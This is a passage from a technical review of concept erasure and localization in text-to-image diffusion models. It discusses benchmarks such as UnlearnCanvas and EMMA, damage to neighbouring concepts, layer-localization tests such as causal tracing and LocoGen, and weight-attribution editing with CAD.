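| Grey squares only | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| No buildings of any kind | 100 | 95 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| One church in ten survives, all else intact | 90 | 100 | 95 | 94.7 |

Two useless models each score 0.5 on the ordinary average. They score 0 on the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b) for scores a and b, which Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) use for that kind of balance in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. But the model that lost every building still ranks above the careful edit in the last row, because the damage is limited to five concepts out of a hundred and barely lowers the average retention score.

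Upman and colleagues produced a real example of the useless model in the first row. With one setting, their attempt to erase Bruce Lee barely affected images of Tom Cruise, but it also left Bruce Lee almost intact, with a CLIP score of 29.99, close to the unedited model's.

### UnlearnCanvas

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a data set for measuring whether an edit removes its target and preserves other concepts, for styles as well as objects. Styles had been hard to measure reliably. A classifier trained on real paintings recognised the style of 85.4 per cent of new paintings but only 56.7 per cent of images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model.

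Zhang and colleagues therefore took 20 photographs of each of 20 objects and used a commercial service to render every photograph in 60 styles. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on these pictures, and trained classifiers to recognise the styles and objects. Every prompt names one of each, such as a dog in the style of Van Gogh, which allows three scores after an erasure:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images for the target that the classifier does not assign to the target.
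- In-domain retention is accuracy on other concepts of the same type, for example other styles after the erasure of a style.
- Cross-domain retention is accuracy on the other type, for example objects after the erasure of a style.

The table shows three of the nine methods compared. SalUn retrains selected weights so that the model draws a randomly chosen concept in place of the target.

| Method | Style: unlearning | Style: in-domain | Style: cross-domain | Object: unlearning | Object: in-domain | Object: cross-domain |
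|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

ESD and UCE remove styles about equally well, but after UCE the model fails to draw the requested object more than half the time. SalUn is less effective at removing styles but preserves far more of the model's other abilities.

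After ESD erased an object, the classifiers' most common label for the new images was usually "Sea" or "Trees", because the images contained no clear object and their textures looked like waves or foliage. ESD therefore scored low on erasing the sea itself, although the same kind of vague image counted as a success for the other 19 objects.

Narrower targets were harder to erase without damaging related concepts. When the target was a combination such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, ESD avoided it in 91.4 per cent of images, but the model drew other objects in that style correctly only 4.9 per cent of the time, and the same object in other styles 14.7 per cent of the time. Repeated edits can also cause sudden damage. When UCE erased six styles one after another, its average retention fell from 81.4 to 29.4 per cent after the second.

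None of the three scores measures whether a picture has visible defects. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) adds an artifact rate, which uses a model that can interpret images to check for them. The extra training on UnlearnCanvas may also have changed how the model represents these styles and objects, so results about where concepts are stored may not apply to the original Stable Diffusion.

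### Other words for the same thing

Most of these tests name the target in a short, standard phrase. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) varied the phrase by combining each of 79 everyday objects with a size, a colour and a material. Each attribute has three values or can be left out, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. They tested six erasure methods, with four images per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images checked whether the objects appeared, and their results for each method agreed to within about three percentage points.

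Erasing "car" should also erase variants such as "small red car". Across all such variants, the unedited model drew the target about 92 per cent of the time. After erasure, it still appeared about 23 per cent of the time with RECE, the most thorough of the six methods, and about 34 per cent with SPM, which adds small adapters to the network. One illustration shows models that no longer draw a refrigerator on request but still draw a "large red metallic refrigerator". This is a single example, with no count of how often it happens.

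Erasing a broad category usually did little to stop prompts for its members from producing it. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other specific vehicles still produced a vehicle in 94.2 per cent of images, compared with 95.7 per cent before. Most of the eleven categories showed a similar pattern, but kitchen items were among the exceptions, falling from 94.5 to 63.1 per cent. Saha and colleagues count images that still show the erased category as evasion, which is fair if the aim was a model that produces no vehicles. But UCE edited the output for "vehicle", and "car" has its own text vector.

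The study also found that attributes sometimes moved to the wrong object. When a prompt paired a described target with a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird, the unedited model gave the attribute to the second object about 35 per cent of the time. After erasure, this rose to 52–61 per cent, with some images showing wooden birds.

Wei and colleagues go further by leaving the concept's name out of the prompt. Their benchmark, EMMA, covers 206 concepts, and for each object ChatGPT wrote synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones. One describes a dog as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The erasure score is the share of images in which a classifier does not find the target concept.

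| Model, objects only | Score when the prompt names the target (%) | Score for long descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.7 | 23.2 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 |

MACE ranks first at erasing an object when the prompt names it, but UCE ranks first when the prompt only describes it. The other rows should be compared with the unedited one, because the original model also misses the object in 23.2 per cent of the images from long descriptions. It produces the object in the remaining 76.8 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent after MACE, so the edited model keeps more than a third of its original ability to generate the object from a description.

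The same test is almost uninformative for celebrities. The unedited model already scores 96.0 per cent on short descriptions because it can't identify the person from them, so an edit that did nothing would score just as high.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Real erasure methods also damage concepts they weren't meant to erase, like the buildings in the invented table. *EMMA* measures retention separately for randomly chosen concepts and for the five most similar to the target. For objects, the unedited model scores about 94 per cent on both. After erasure with MACE, it scores 91.6 per cent on the random concepts and 79.4 per cent on the similar ones. After ESD, the scores are 87.8 and 74.6 per cent. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also tests for damage to similar concepts, using pairs such as cat and tiger or goldfish and koi.

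Single cases can be much worse than these averages. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", accuracy on wine glasses fell from about 91 per cent to below 50 with all four methods they report for it. Shi and colleagues used dog breeds, which are even more alike. MACE removed the Chesapeake Bay retriever completely, but the model then drew only 42.6 per cent of the other breeds correctly. With GLoCE, which confines its edit to the part of the image where the target appears, the model drew 74.5 per cent of the other breeds correctly but still drew the retriever in 84 per cent of attempts.

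Some neighbouring concepts may share weights, which researchers call entanglement, but damage to a neighbour doesn't prove it. Similar concepts also have similar text vectors, so an edit to one vector can move others, as in the two-dimensional example. The amount of damage also varies with the method for the same target, so it can't depend on the concepts alone.

Upman and colleagues tried to separate what a target shares with its neighbours from what is specific to it. They started from AdaVD, a method that leaves the weights alone and, during generation, subtracts the part of each cross-attention value vector that lies along the target's direction t. For a celebrity, t also contains whatever all faces have in common. Their own method, CARE, collects the value vectors of M other concepts as the rows of a matrix B and subtracts along a corrected direction:

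d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose t = (1, 1), where the first number represents general face structure and the second the target's own features, and BᵀB/M is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0. With γ = 0.2, the first number in t is divided by 1.0 and the second by 0.2, so d = (1, 5), and the subtraction mostly affects the target's own features. With γ = 10, the two numbers in d are nearly equal, and CARE behaves like AdaVD.

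Bruce Lee serves as the example of a separable identity and Melania Trump as the example of an entangled one. The CLIP score for Bruce Lee fell from 30.77 to 20.67 with AdaVD and to 18.42 with CARE. CARE also disturbed pictures of Tom Cruise less than AdaVD did, with an FID of 5.89 compared with 13.11. The score for Melania Trump fell less, from 29.80 to 23.28 with AdaVD and to 21.90 with CARE, and CARE disturbed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did, with an FID of 6.85 compared with 6.52.

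There is little evidence for the labels "entangled" and "separable". Erasing the "entangled" Melania Trump with AdaVD disturbed Tom Cruise less than erasing the "separable" Bruce Lee did, with an FID of 5.74 against 13.11. Her CLIP score could also have dropped less for another reason, such as the replacement person still fitting her name fairly well. A better test would measure how much two identities overlap before the edit, then check across many pairs whether the overlap predicts the damage.

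### What a fair test of amplification needs

There seems to be no benchmark for amplification comparable to UnlearnCanvas or EMMA. Nguyen and colleagues, who amplified several ImageNette objects, reported accuracy on the target and on the other classes, as in the tests of erasure. Those two measures would detect a model that draws a cassette player for every prompt, but not an otherwise normal model that draws the same cassette player every time someone asks for one.

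The method used to score the images should also be independent of the edit. Nguyen and colleagues chose five example photographs of each object from those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, then used a ResNet-50 again to score the results. The edit could therefore favour features that the classifier relies on without making the object clearer to a person. Using several unrelated checkers, as Saha and colleagues did with four, would reduce this risk. Human raters would reduce it further, especially if they compared images that the edited and unedited models generated from the same noise, without knowing which model made each image.

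Variety is easy to check with LPIPS, an existing metric. The LPIPS distances between images generated from the same prompt with different starting noise should not shrink after the edit. Longer prompts can test whether the model still follows the prompt. If the prompt is "a cassette player on a red chair", there should still be a red chair in the image, and prompts that don't mention a cassette player shouldn't produce one.

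An amplified model should also beat what a user could get from the original without editing it. If an edit raises the success rate from 7 to 30 per cent, but a more detailed prompt raises it to 28, the edit adds very little. *ConceptMix++* (2025) already uses this kind of prompt optimisation in benchmarking image models.

Stronger classifier-free guidance is the other obvious alternative, but automatic scores are biased towards it. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows images of an astronaut riding a horse, generated at guidance scales of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. HPS v2, a network that predicts which images people prefer, scored them 31.45, 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, even though the colours became oversaturated and the quality declined. CLIP scores also rose with guidance in the same tests.

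The paper's remedy is to work out how much ordinary guidance a new method is equivalent to. Let Δ be the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions, and let m be the total shift that the new method makes from the unprompted prediction. The effective guidance scale is

ω = (m · Δ) / ‖Δ‖²

Suppose the latent has only two numbers, with Δ = (0.10, 0) and m = (1.00, 0.30). Then ω = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, so the new method acts like guidance at a scale of 10, plus a shift of 0.30 in a direction that guidance can't produce. A fair comparison is therefore with the ordinary model at a scale of 10, even if the new method's nominal scale is 7.5.

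The researchers used this comparison to test eight methods for improving images during generation, and all eight won less often once the guidance was matched. One was a decoy the researchers designed, which randomly blanks out words in the prompt to create a weaker prediction for the model to steer away from. It raised the preference scores without improving the images.

These methods aim to improve images in general. *Concept Guidance* (2026), for instance, strengthens the influence of selected layers during generation to repair misspelled text and malformed hands. The same comparison would also suit the amplification of a single concept. For edited weights, one could compute m from the edited model and Δ from the original. If the original model generated cassette players just as often at the matching scale, the edit would not be evidence that the changed weights had been suppressing them.

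## Finding the layers that carry a concept

Some researchers run experiments to find the layers that matter for a concept, then edit only those layers, whereas the layers edited in ESD and UCE were chosen by reasoning. Some experiments corrupt the prompt and test which layer can restore the concept. Others keep the prompt but withhold the concept's name from a few layers at a time.

### Restoring one layer at a time

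The restoration test, also called causal tracing, comes from research on language models. Basu and colleagues applied it to image models to look for four things a prompt can specify: objects, styles, colours and actions. For objects, they combined 24 everyday things with seven places, which gave 168 prompts, such as a photo of a dog in a forest. For styles, they combined 80 objects with seven artists or art movements, and for colours, they combined the same 80 objects with seven colours. They left out counting and viewpoint because the unedited model often gets these wrong, so there is no correct result to restore.

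As described earlier, the test spoils the key word and then copies one layer's activity back from a normal run. The layer's score is its indirect effect, the change that this copying makes to the CLIP score for the original prompt:

effect of layer a = | CLIP(picture with a restored, prompt) − CLIP(spoiled picture, prompt) |

The spoiled picture is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues ranked the layers by the first of the two scores. To choose a threshold, they took ten prompts for each attribute and asked people whether the restored pictures matched them. They then averaged the CLIP scores of each layer that worked across all ten prompts, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set.

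The layers that passed were scattered across the UNet's 70 layers, with more in the half that enlarges the grid than in the half that shrinks it. Which layers passed also depended on the attribute. For example, restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers failed, but one in the middle of the UNet restored actions. Most of the layers that passed were self-attention layers and residual blocks, which contain the convolutions. In language models, by contrast, the same test had traced facts to a few neighbouring layers.

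Basu and colleagues conclude that knowledge is distributed across the UNet, but some of these layers may only pass on what others have computed. For instance, copying the UNet's final output at every step would reproduce the original picture exactly, because that output is the noise prediction itself. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the whole prompt instead of one word, and restoring certain layers still brought back nearly the original picture. Those layers' activity must already have contained most of what the prompt contributes.

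Restoring a single cross-attention layer is rarely enough to bring a concept back, but this doesn't show that the layers matter little as a group. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, and each receives the prompt directly, so restoring one leaves the other 15 with the noisy word. UCE, which edits all the cross-attention layers and only those, can stop a model from drawing French horns altogether.

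### One place in the text encoder

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Each of its 12 blocks has a self-attention layer, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Basu and colleagues found that restoration worked in only one place, which was the same for all four attributes: the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", that word is "Gogh". Its position is the first that can contain the whole name, because this encoder passes information only forwards.

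The result may depend more on how early the repair happens than on where the encoder stores its knowledge of Van Gogh. Restoring the first layer gives all the later blocks a better input. By the time a late layer runs, the earlier blocks have already processed the noise, and fixing that one layer's output doesn't reverse the effects.

### DiffQuickFix

Basu and colleagues used this finding to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix. It changes a single matrix, the one that produces the output of the encoder's first self-attention layer. The user supplies pairs of captions, each with an original and a replacement. For pair i, kᵢ is the matrix's input at the last subject word of the original caption, and vᵢ is the output that the old matrix gives for the replacement. The new matrix minimises

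Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

and the solution is

W = (λ W_old + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) · (λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

DiffQuickFix does the same kind of calculation as UCE, but in a different part of the model. Its λ term, which keeps the new matrix close to the old one, is mathematically identical to UCE's axis terms. Unlike UCE, it has no list of concepts to preserve.

With a single pair of captions, the solution reduces to the old matrix plus a correction:

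W = W_old + (v − W_old k) kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

If ‖k‖² = 4 and λ = 1, the output for k moves 4/5 of the way from its old value to v. The output for any other input k′ moves in the same direction, by (k · k′)/5 of that distance. It moves a fifth of the distance if k · k′ = 1, and doesn't move if the two inputs are at right angles. Names with similar vectors therefore change together, as they do with UCE.

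An edit takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that this is about 1,000 times faster than retraining methods such as ESD, with comparable CLIP scores for the erased concepts. The method can also replace outdated facts. After an edit to the phrase "President of the United States", the CLIP score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29 (these scores are not multiplied by 100). Basu and colleagues also removed ten concepts in one edit and, in another test, 50 artists' styles.

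They then applied the same formula to the self-attention layers of the other eleven blocks, and the pictures barely changed. Like SPEED's comparison of keys and values, this is better evidence than a single successful edit, but it tests only one editing method. Wang and Veitch argue that judging a location requires the best possible edit there, and DiffQuickFix may work better in some layers than others. Its formula uses only the last subject word, and by the later blocks, later words in the prompt may also carry information about the name. The few-shot unlearning method described earlier erases concepts by training attention weights in the encoder's last layer, where DiffQuickFix fails.

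### The single place disappears in newer models

A follow-up paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), repeated the restoration test on other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same single place in its text encoder as version 1.5. Neither SD-XL (a larger Stable Diffusion model) nor DeepFloyd (which uses a different kind of text encoder) has such a place.

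The UNets also differed. In SD-XL, only about 5 per cent of the layers could restore a concept, and in DeepFloyd no layer restored one strongly.

The paper suggests that the single place arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SD-XL combines the outputs of two CLIP encoders, so restoring a layer in one may leave the noise in the other. DeepFloyd uses T5, in which every word can receive information from every other word, including later ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on two exceptions, and both could be true even if SD-XL and DeepFloyd store concepts no more diffusely than the older models do.

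### Withholding the name from a few layers

Restoration did not identify a usable target in these models, so the 2024 paper introduced a different test, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the vectors of another prompt. In a test for Van Gogh's style, for instance, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while the chosen layers receive "a painting". If the style disappears from the image, the chosen layers count as controlling it.

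The search works as follows:

1. Choose a group size m and try every group of m adjacent cross-attention layers.
2. For each group, generate pictures from a set of prompts, with the replacement text in that group only.
3. Compute the average CLIP score for the original prompts. The group with the lowest score has the most control over the style or object.
4. Repeat with different sizes, and keep the smallest m for which some group passes a threshold.

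Restricting the search to adjacent layers keeps it short. With 16 layers and groups of two (m = 2), there are 15 groups to try instead of 120. However, the search can't find two distant layers that work together. For facts, the replacement text is the updated answer, such as "Joe Biden" for the US president, and the best group is the one with the highest score for that answer.

The table shows where the best group began in four models. The groups contained between two and five layers.

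| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

It is unclear how many layers each group contains. The paper's appendix numbers each layer's key and value matrices separately, so a group of two starting at 8 could be two layers or the two matrices of one layer.

Basu and colleagues take the match between OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a sign that architecture matters more than training data. But OpenJourney is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, so the locations may have carried over with the weights. DeepFloyd didn't fit the pattern, because its locations depended on the prompt. The best group of layers began at layer 12 for Van Gogh and 16 for Monet, and at layer 6 for the British monarch and 12 for the US president.

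LocoGen's result is compatible with the earlier restoration test, in which cross-attention mattered little, if several layers have to act together. Withholding the name from the right layers removes the style, even though restoring it in one layer isn't enough to bring the style back. The reverse swap would test this explanation by giving the name to the selected layers and "a painting" to all the others. If the style then appeared, those layers would be sufficient as well as necessary.

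Five people also compared 132 pairs of pictures, each pair made with and without the swap, and rated how far the attribute had changed from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The paper reports that the swap had an effect in 92.58 per cent of cases, but this counts every rating of 2 or more as an effect.

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more (%) | Rated 3 or more (%) | Rated 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3 | 63.6 | 13.9 |
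| Objects | 92.2 | 81.1 | 39.4 |
| Facts | 100 | 95.8 | 59.2 |

Most swaps weakened an artist's style without removing it, which suggests that other layers also contribute to the style. The study would have been more informative if the raters had also seen pictures made with the swap in other layers.

### Editing the layers that LocoGen finds

LocoEdit applies a closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, only to the key and value matrices of the selected layers. It lowered the CLIP scores of erased styles and objects in all four models in the table, though the drop for styles was smaller in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. It had little effect on ordinary prompts, whose average CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after removing a style and 29.40 after removing an object.

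Basu and colleagues report that editing the selected layers works better than editing all of them, but they support this only with example pictures. They also switched off 50 or 100 of 1,280 activations in the selected layers. This weakened artists' styles, an early hint that a concept might depend on a few weights, but it also reduced image quality somewhat.

LocoGen found layers in DeepFloyd where withholding a concept's name removes the concept, but after LocoEdit edited those layers, the model produced nonsensical pictures. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 encoder. LocoEdit changes the encoder's output for the last word of a name, while T5 spreads information about the name across the other words of the prompt.

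### Searching diffusion transformers

Testing every group of layers is slow in large models. Zarei and colleagues avoid the search by measuring how much each word of the prompt adds to the picture at each block of a diffusion transformer. They call this measure the attention contribution. For word j and image patch i it is

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ attnₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ ‖

An attention layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the sum runs over these heads h. attnₕ(i, j) is the share of patch i's attention that goes to word j, vₕ(j) is the word's value vector, and Oₕ is the matrix that converts the head's result into the form the rest of the network uses. Suppose the word gets half of the attention in the first head, where its converted value is (2, 0), and a quarter in the second, where its converted value is (0, 4). Together the heads add (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1,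 1), so the contribution is the length of this vector, √2, or about 1.41. If the converted value in the second head were (−4, 0), the two heads would cancel out and the contribution would be zero.

Zarei and colleagues average this number over all patches and many prompts and starting noises, then rank the blocks. The score measures the length of what a word adds, not its direction. A word with a high score at a block therefore strongly affects the picture there, but not necessarily in the way that makes Van Gogh's style recognisable.

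A swap like LocoGen's checks the ranking by giving the K highest-ranked blocks a neutral version of the prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, this only requires replacing the text that the cross-attention layers in those blocks receive. In FLUX, the model runs once with each prompt, and the text states from the neutral run are copied into the selected blocks of the original run.

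Their test set covers 1,108 artists, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of sensitive content, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks and 40 animals. Depending on the category, they judged the pictures with CLIP, with a model that answers questions about images, or with a network trained to compare styles.

In PixArt-α, withholding the name from 4 of the 28 blocks removed the style of about 80 per cent of the artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks, and its output suggested that abstract, simple styles need few blocks, while detailed, textured ones need many. This is only a hypothesis, since GPT-4o generated it from the artists' names. Alternatively, PixArt-α may imitate some artists only faintly, so that a small disturbance is enough to push their styles below the threshold.

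The pattern also varied between models and kinds of concept. The effect was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA, a smaller and faster model, and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks were much easier to remove than animals, and for characters a swap in just two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score.

The FLUX results are harder to interpret than those for PixArt-α because each FLUX block passes its updated text to the next. Unless the program restores the original text after a swap, later blocks also receive text without the name, so a swap in two blocks can have the same effect as a swap in many. The model might also still draw the right animal for a reason unrelated to storage, since a prompt for "an animal" standing on a mountain cliff may be enough to suggest which one.

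Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive search, similar to LocoGen's, over every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the CLIP score for artists' styles by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the six top-ranked blocks. On the style-comparison score, the drops were 0.0812 and 0.0700. The ranking is about 28 times faster than the search, and its blocks have roughly 85 per cent of the best run's effect. It doesn't find the most effective blocks, even though the search was limited to consecutive ones.

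### Retraining only the selected blocks

If the highest-ranked blocks matter most for a concept, retraining them should change that concept while leaving the rest of the model alone. Zarei and colleagues tested this on the 30 artists that PixArt-α imitates best. They generated pictures from prompts for "a painting", added the artist's name to the captions, and trained the model on the captioned pictures until the name produced an ordinary painting.

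Training 5 of the 28 blocks erased the styles about as well as training the whole model. It also did less damage to other styles and to general image quality, ran 15 to 20 per cent faster and used about 30 per cent less memory.

They did the same for personalization, which teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs. To add a particular dog, they found the blocks that contribute most for the word "dog" and trained nine of them. Compared with a fully retrained model, the result followed prompts more faithfully, such as one for the dog in origami style, and better kept huskies and golden retrievers distinct from the new dog.

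These savings are useful, but both are measured against retraining everything. Retraining only five blocks leaves the other 23 unchanged, which probably limits the damage whichever five are chosen. To show that the ranking picked the right blocks, the experiment would need a second model with five randomly chosen blocks retrained the same way.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) did make a comparison with random layers, but for a different kind of concept: choices that the prompt doesn't specify, such as whether "a photo of a person" shows a man or a woman. Swapping prompts can't locate such a choice, because there is no word to withhold.

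Researchers generated many pictures from an open prompt and labeled them with a classifier. For each layer and denoising step, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the layer's activations. Probes after self-attention layers were more accurate than those after cross-attention layers, especially near the middle of the UNet.

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so Zaleska and colleagues also changed the activations. A probe's weights give a direction s that separates, say, men from women, and steering adds a multiple of it to the layer's activations H during generation:

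H′ = H + α · s

The measure of remaining bias is the distance between the desired and actual proportions. For two genders, the original model's score of 0.564 is equivalent to a split of about 90 to 10, and a score of zero would mean an even split.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
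| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Retraining cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Retraining self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked far better after self-attention for all three attributes. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention determines these attributes by combining random cues from different parts of the early image into one consistent person. For age and race, however, retraining cross-attention reduced the bias more than retraining self-attention, which left the model slightly more biased on age than before. Retraining alone could therefore have led to the conclusion that cross-attention was the better place to intervene for those two attributes.

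Zaleska and colleagues compared selected layers with random ones in SD-XL, which typically draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden when the prompt asks for the US president. They steered 100 pictures towards Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the most accurate probes succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 91 per cent but changed the pictures much more. The selected layers are better places to intervene, but steering random layers still worked about half the time, so the choice of president isn't confined to the selected ones.

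### Whether finding a layer helps in editing it

The two main tests locate different things. Withholding a name shows where it has to enter the model. If "Van Gogh" never reaches certain cross-attention layers, the brushstrokes may disappear even though the weights that draw them are in the convolution and self-attention layers that follow. The attention contribution has the same limit, because it measures only what the text adds to the image. Restoration, the other main test, can find layers that hold the picture's content during a run, including those that only pass it on.

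In the language-model experiments mentioned earlier, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit. Finding a layer could have helped with editing even without settling where the concept is. They also explain that a successful edit at a located layer is weak support for the method that located it, because the edit doesn't show that stronger signs of localization lead to better edits, that the edit had to be at that layer, or that no other layer would have worked better.

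Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Like image diffusion models, these models generate their output gradually, but they produce text, starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. Park and Jo also checked the locations by estimating each layer's influence from gradients and by setting groups of MLP outputs to zero. In both models, the layer rankings from these checks closely matched those from tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical ranking.

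They then edited facts at every group of four consecutive layers and compared the success rates with the tracing results. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the traced effect faded after the early and middle layers, while edits still worked well across a much broader range of layers. So even when several localization methods agree, their results may not predict where edits work.

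The best word to edit can also differ from the word where tracing finds the strongest effect. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT, the traced effect was strongest at the first word of the subject, but edits succeeded 91 per cent of the time at the last word and 62 per cent at the first. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by measuring editing success directly.

The experiments on image models suggest the same conclusion. Tracing found that cross-attention plays a minor role, yet UCE erases objects by editing only cross-attention. In PixArt-α, an exhaustive search found more effective blocks than those selected by attention contribution. The steering results for SD-XL are the best evidence that localization helps, because steering the selected layers worked better than steering the same number of random layers. For erasure, the closest equivalent is that DiffQuickFix fails in eleven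 of the text encoder's twelve blocks. That result applies to one formula in an encoder design that SD-XL and DeepFloyd no longer use on its own.

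## Erasing a concept by deleting single weights

Experiments on layers divide a network into a few dozen parts. A finer approach scores every weight by how much it contributes to a concept, then deletes the highest-scoring weights. Nguyen and colleagues presented such a method, Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD), at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They stopped Stable Diffusion from drawing churches by deleting about one weight in a thousand, and concluded that the model's knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights.

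### Scoring a weight

Let J measure how strongly a model produces a concept. The direct way to find out what a weight contributes is a knockout, which means setting the weight to zero and measuring J again. The UNet has hundreds of millions of weights, too many to knock out one by one. Shah, Ilyas and Madry had instead deleted random groups of components in other kinds of networks and fitted a linear model to the results. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this took 100,000 trials to examine one prediction of an image classifier and 200,000 for a language model. Each trial would take much longer in a diffusion model, which needs many steps to make a picture.

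CAD replaces the trials with an estimate from calculus. The gradient ∂J/∂wᵢ is the rate at which J changes when weight wᵢ increases slightly. If the program changes the weights from w to w̃, a first-order expansion treats J as a straight line in every weight:

J(w̃) ≈ J(w) + Σᵢ (w̃ᵢ − wᵢ) · ∂J/∂wᵢ

Deleting a set S of weights means that w̃ᵢ = 0 for each weight in S, while the others stay the same. The expansion then becomes

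J(w) − J(w̃) ≈ Σ_{i in S} wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

The left side is how much the deletion lowers J, and each deleted weight contributes one term to the right side. That term, the weight times its gradient, is the weight's attribution score. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients of all the weights.

Take three weights and suppose that J is 5 before any deletion.

| Weight | Gradient | Score | Predicted J after deletion |
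|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 5.1 |

Deleting the first weight weakens the concept, so it is a positive component. Deleting either of the others strengthens the concept, so they are negative components, even though the third weight is a positive number. Deleting all three should lower J by only 0.1, because their effects largely cancel.

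### When the estimate fails

The straight-line estimate assumes that each weight's contribution doesn't depend on the others, which is often false in a neural network. Suppose J = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ and both weights are 1. J is then 1, and deleting either weight alone leaves it at 1. Both gradients are zero, so both scores are zero and CAD would miss these weights, even though deleting them together brings J down to 0. The estimate can also be too high. If J = w₁w₂ and both weights are 1, each has a score of 1, so the predicted fall from deleting both is 2. The real fall is 1, because deleting either weight already brings J to 0.

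To check the estimate, Nguyen and colleagues deleted a small random portion of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured the actual change in J and compared it with the sum of the scores. Over 1,000 such deletions, the predicted and actual changes correlated well.

This supports using the scores as a general guide to small deletions. It is a weaker test of the actual edits, which remove the weights with the most extreme scores at once. A random group contains few such weights, and errors like the two above matter most when many influential weights are removed together.

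### What counts as drawing a church

For erasure, J is the average squared distance between the noise prediction with the target's prompt c and the one with the empty prompt:

J = E ‖ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) − ε̂(zₜ, c, t)‖²

In the earlier guidance example, the two predictions for one number were 0.20 and 0.30, so their squared difference adds 0.01 to the sum. If a deletion halves the gap, this falls to 0.0025. A lower J means the word "church" changes the picture less. Nguyen and colleagues chose this objective over the ordinary training loss because earlier work on erasure had found the training loss less effective.

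With this choice, J measures how far the word moves the prediction, whether or not that makes the image look more like a church. A weight that only passes on the word's influence can therefore score as highly as one that helps to form the steeple. The program also holds the unprompted prediction fixed when it calculates the gradients, but actually deleting a weight changes both the prompted and unprompted predictions, because the same UNet produces them.

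The erasure algorithm, CAD-Erase, has four steps:

1. Generate pictures from a prompt for the target concept.
2. Calculate J on noisy versions of these pictures, along with the gradient for every weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient.
4. In each row of each matrix being edited, set the weights with the highest positive scores to zero, up to a fixed percentage of the row.

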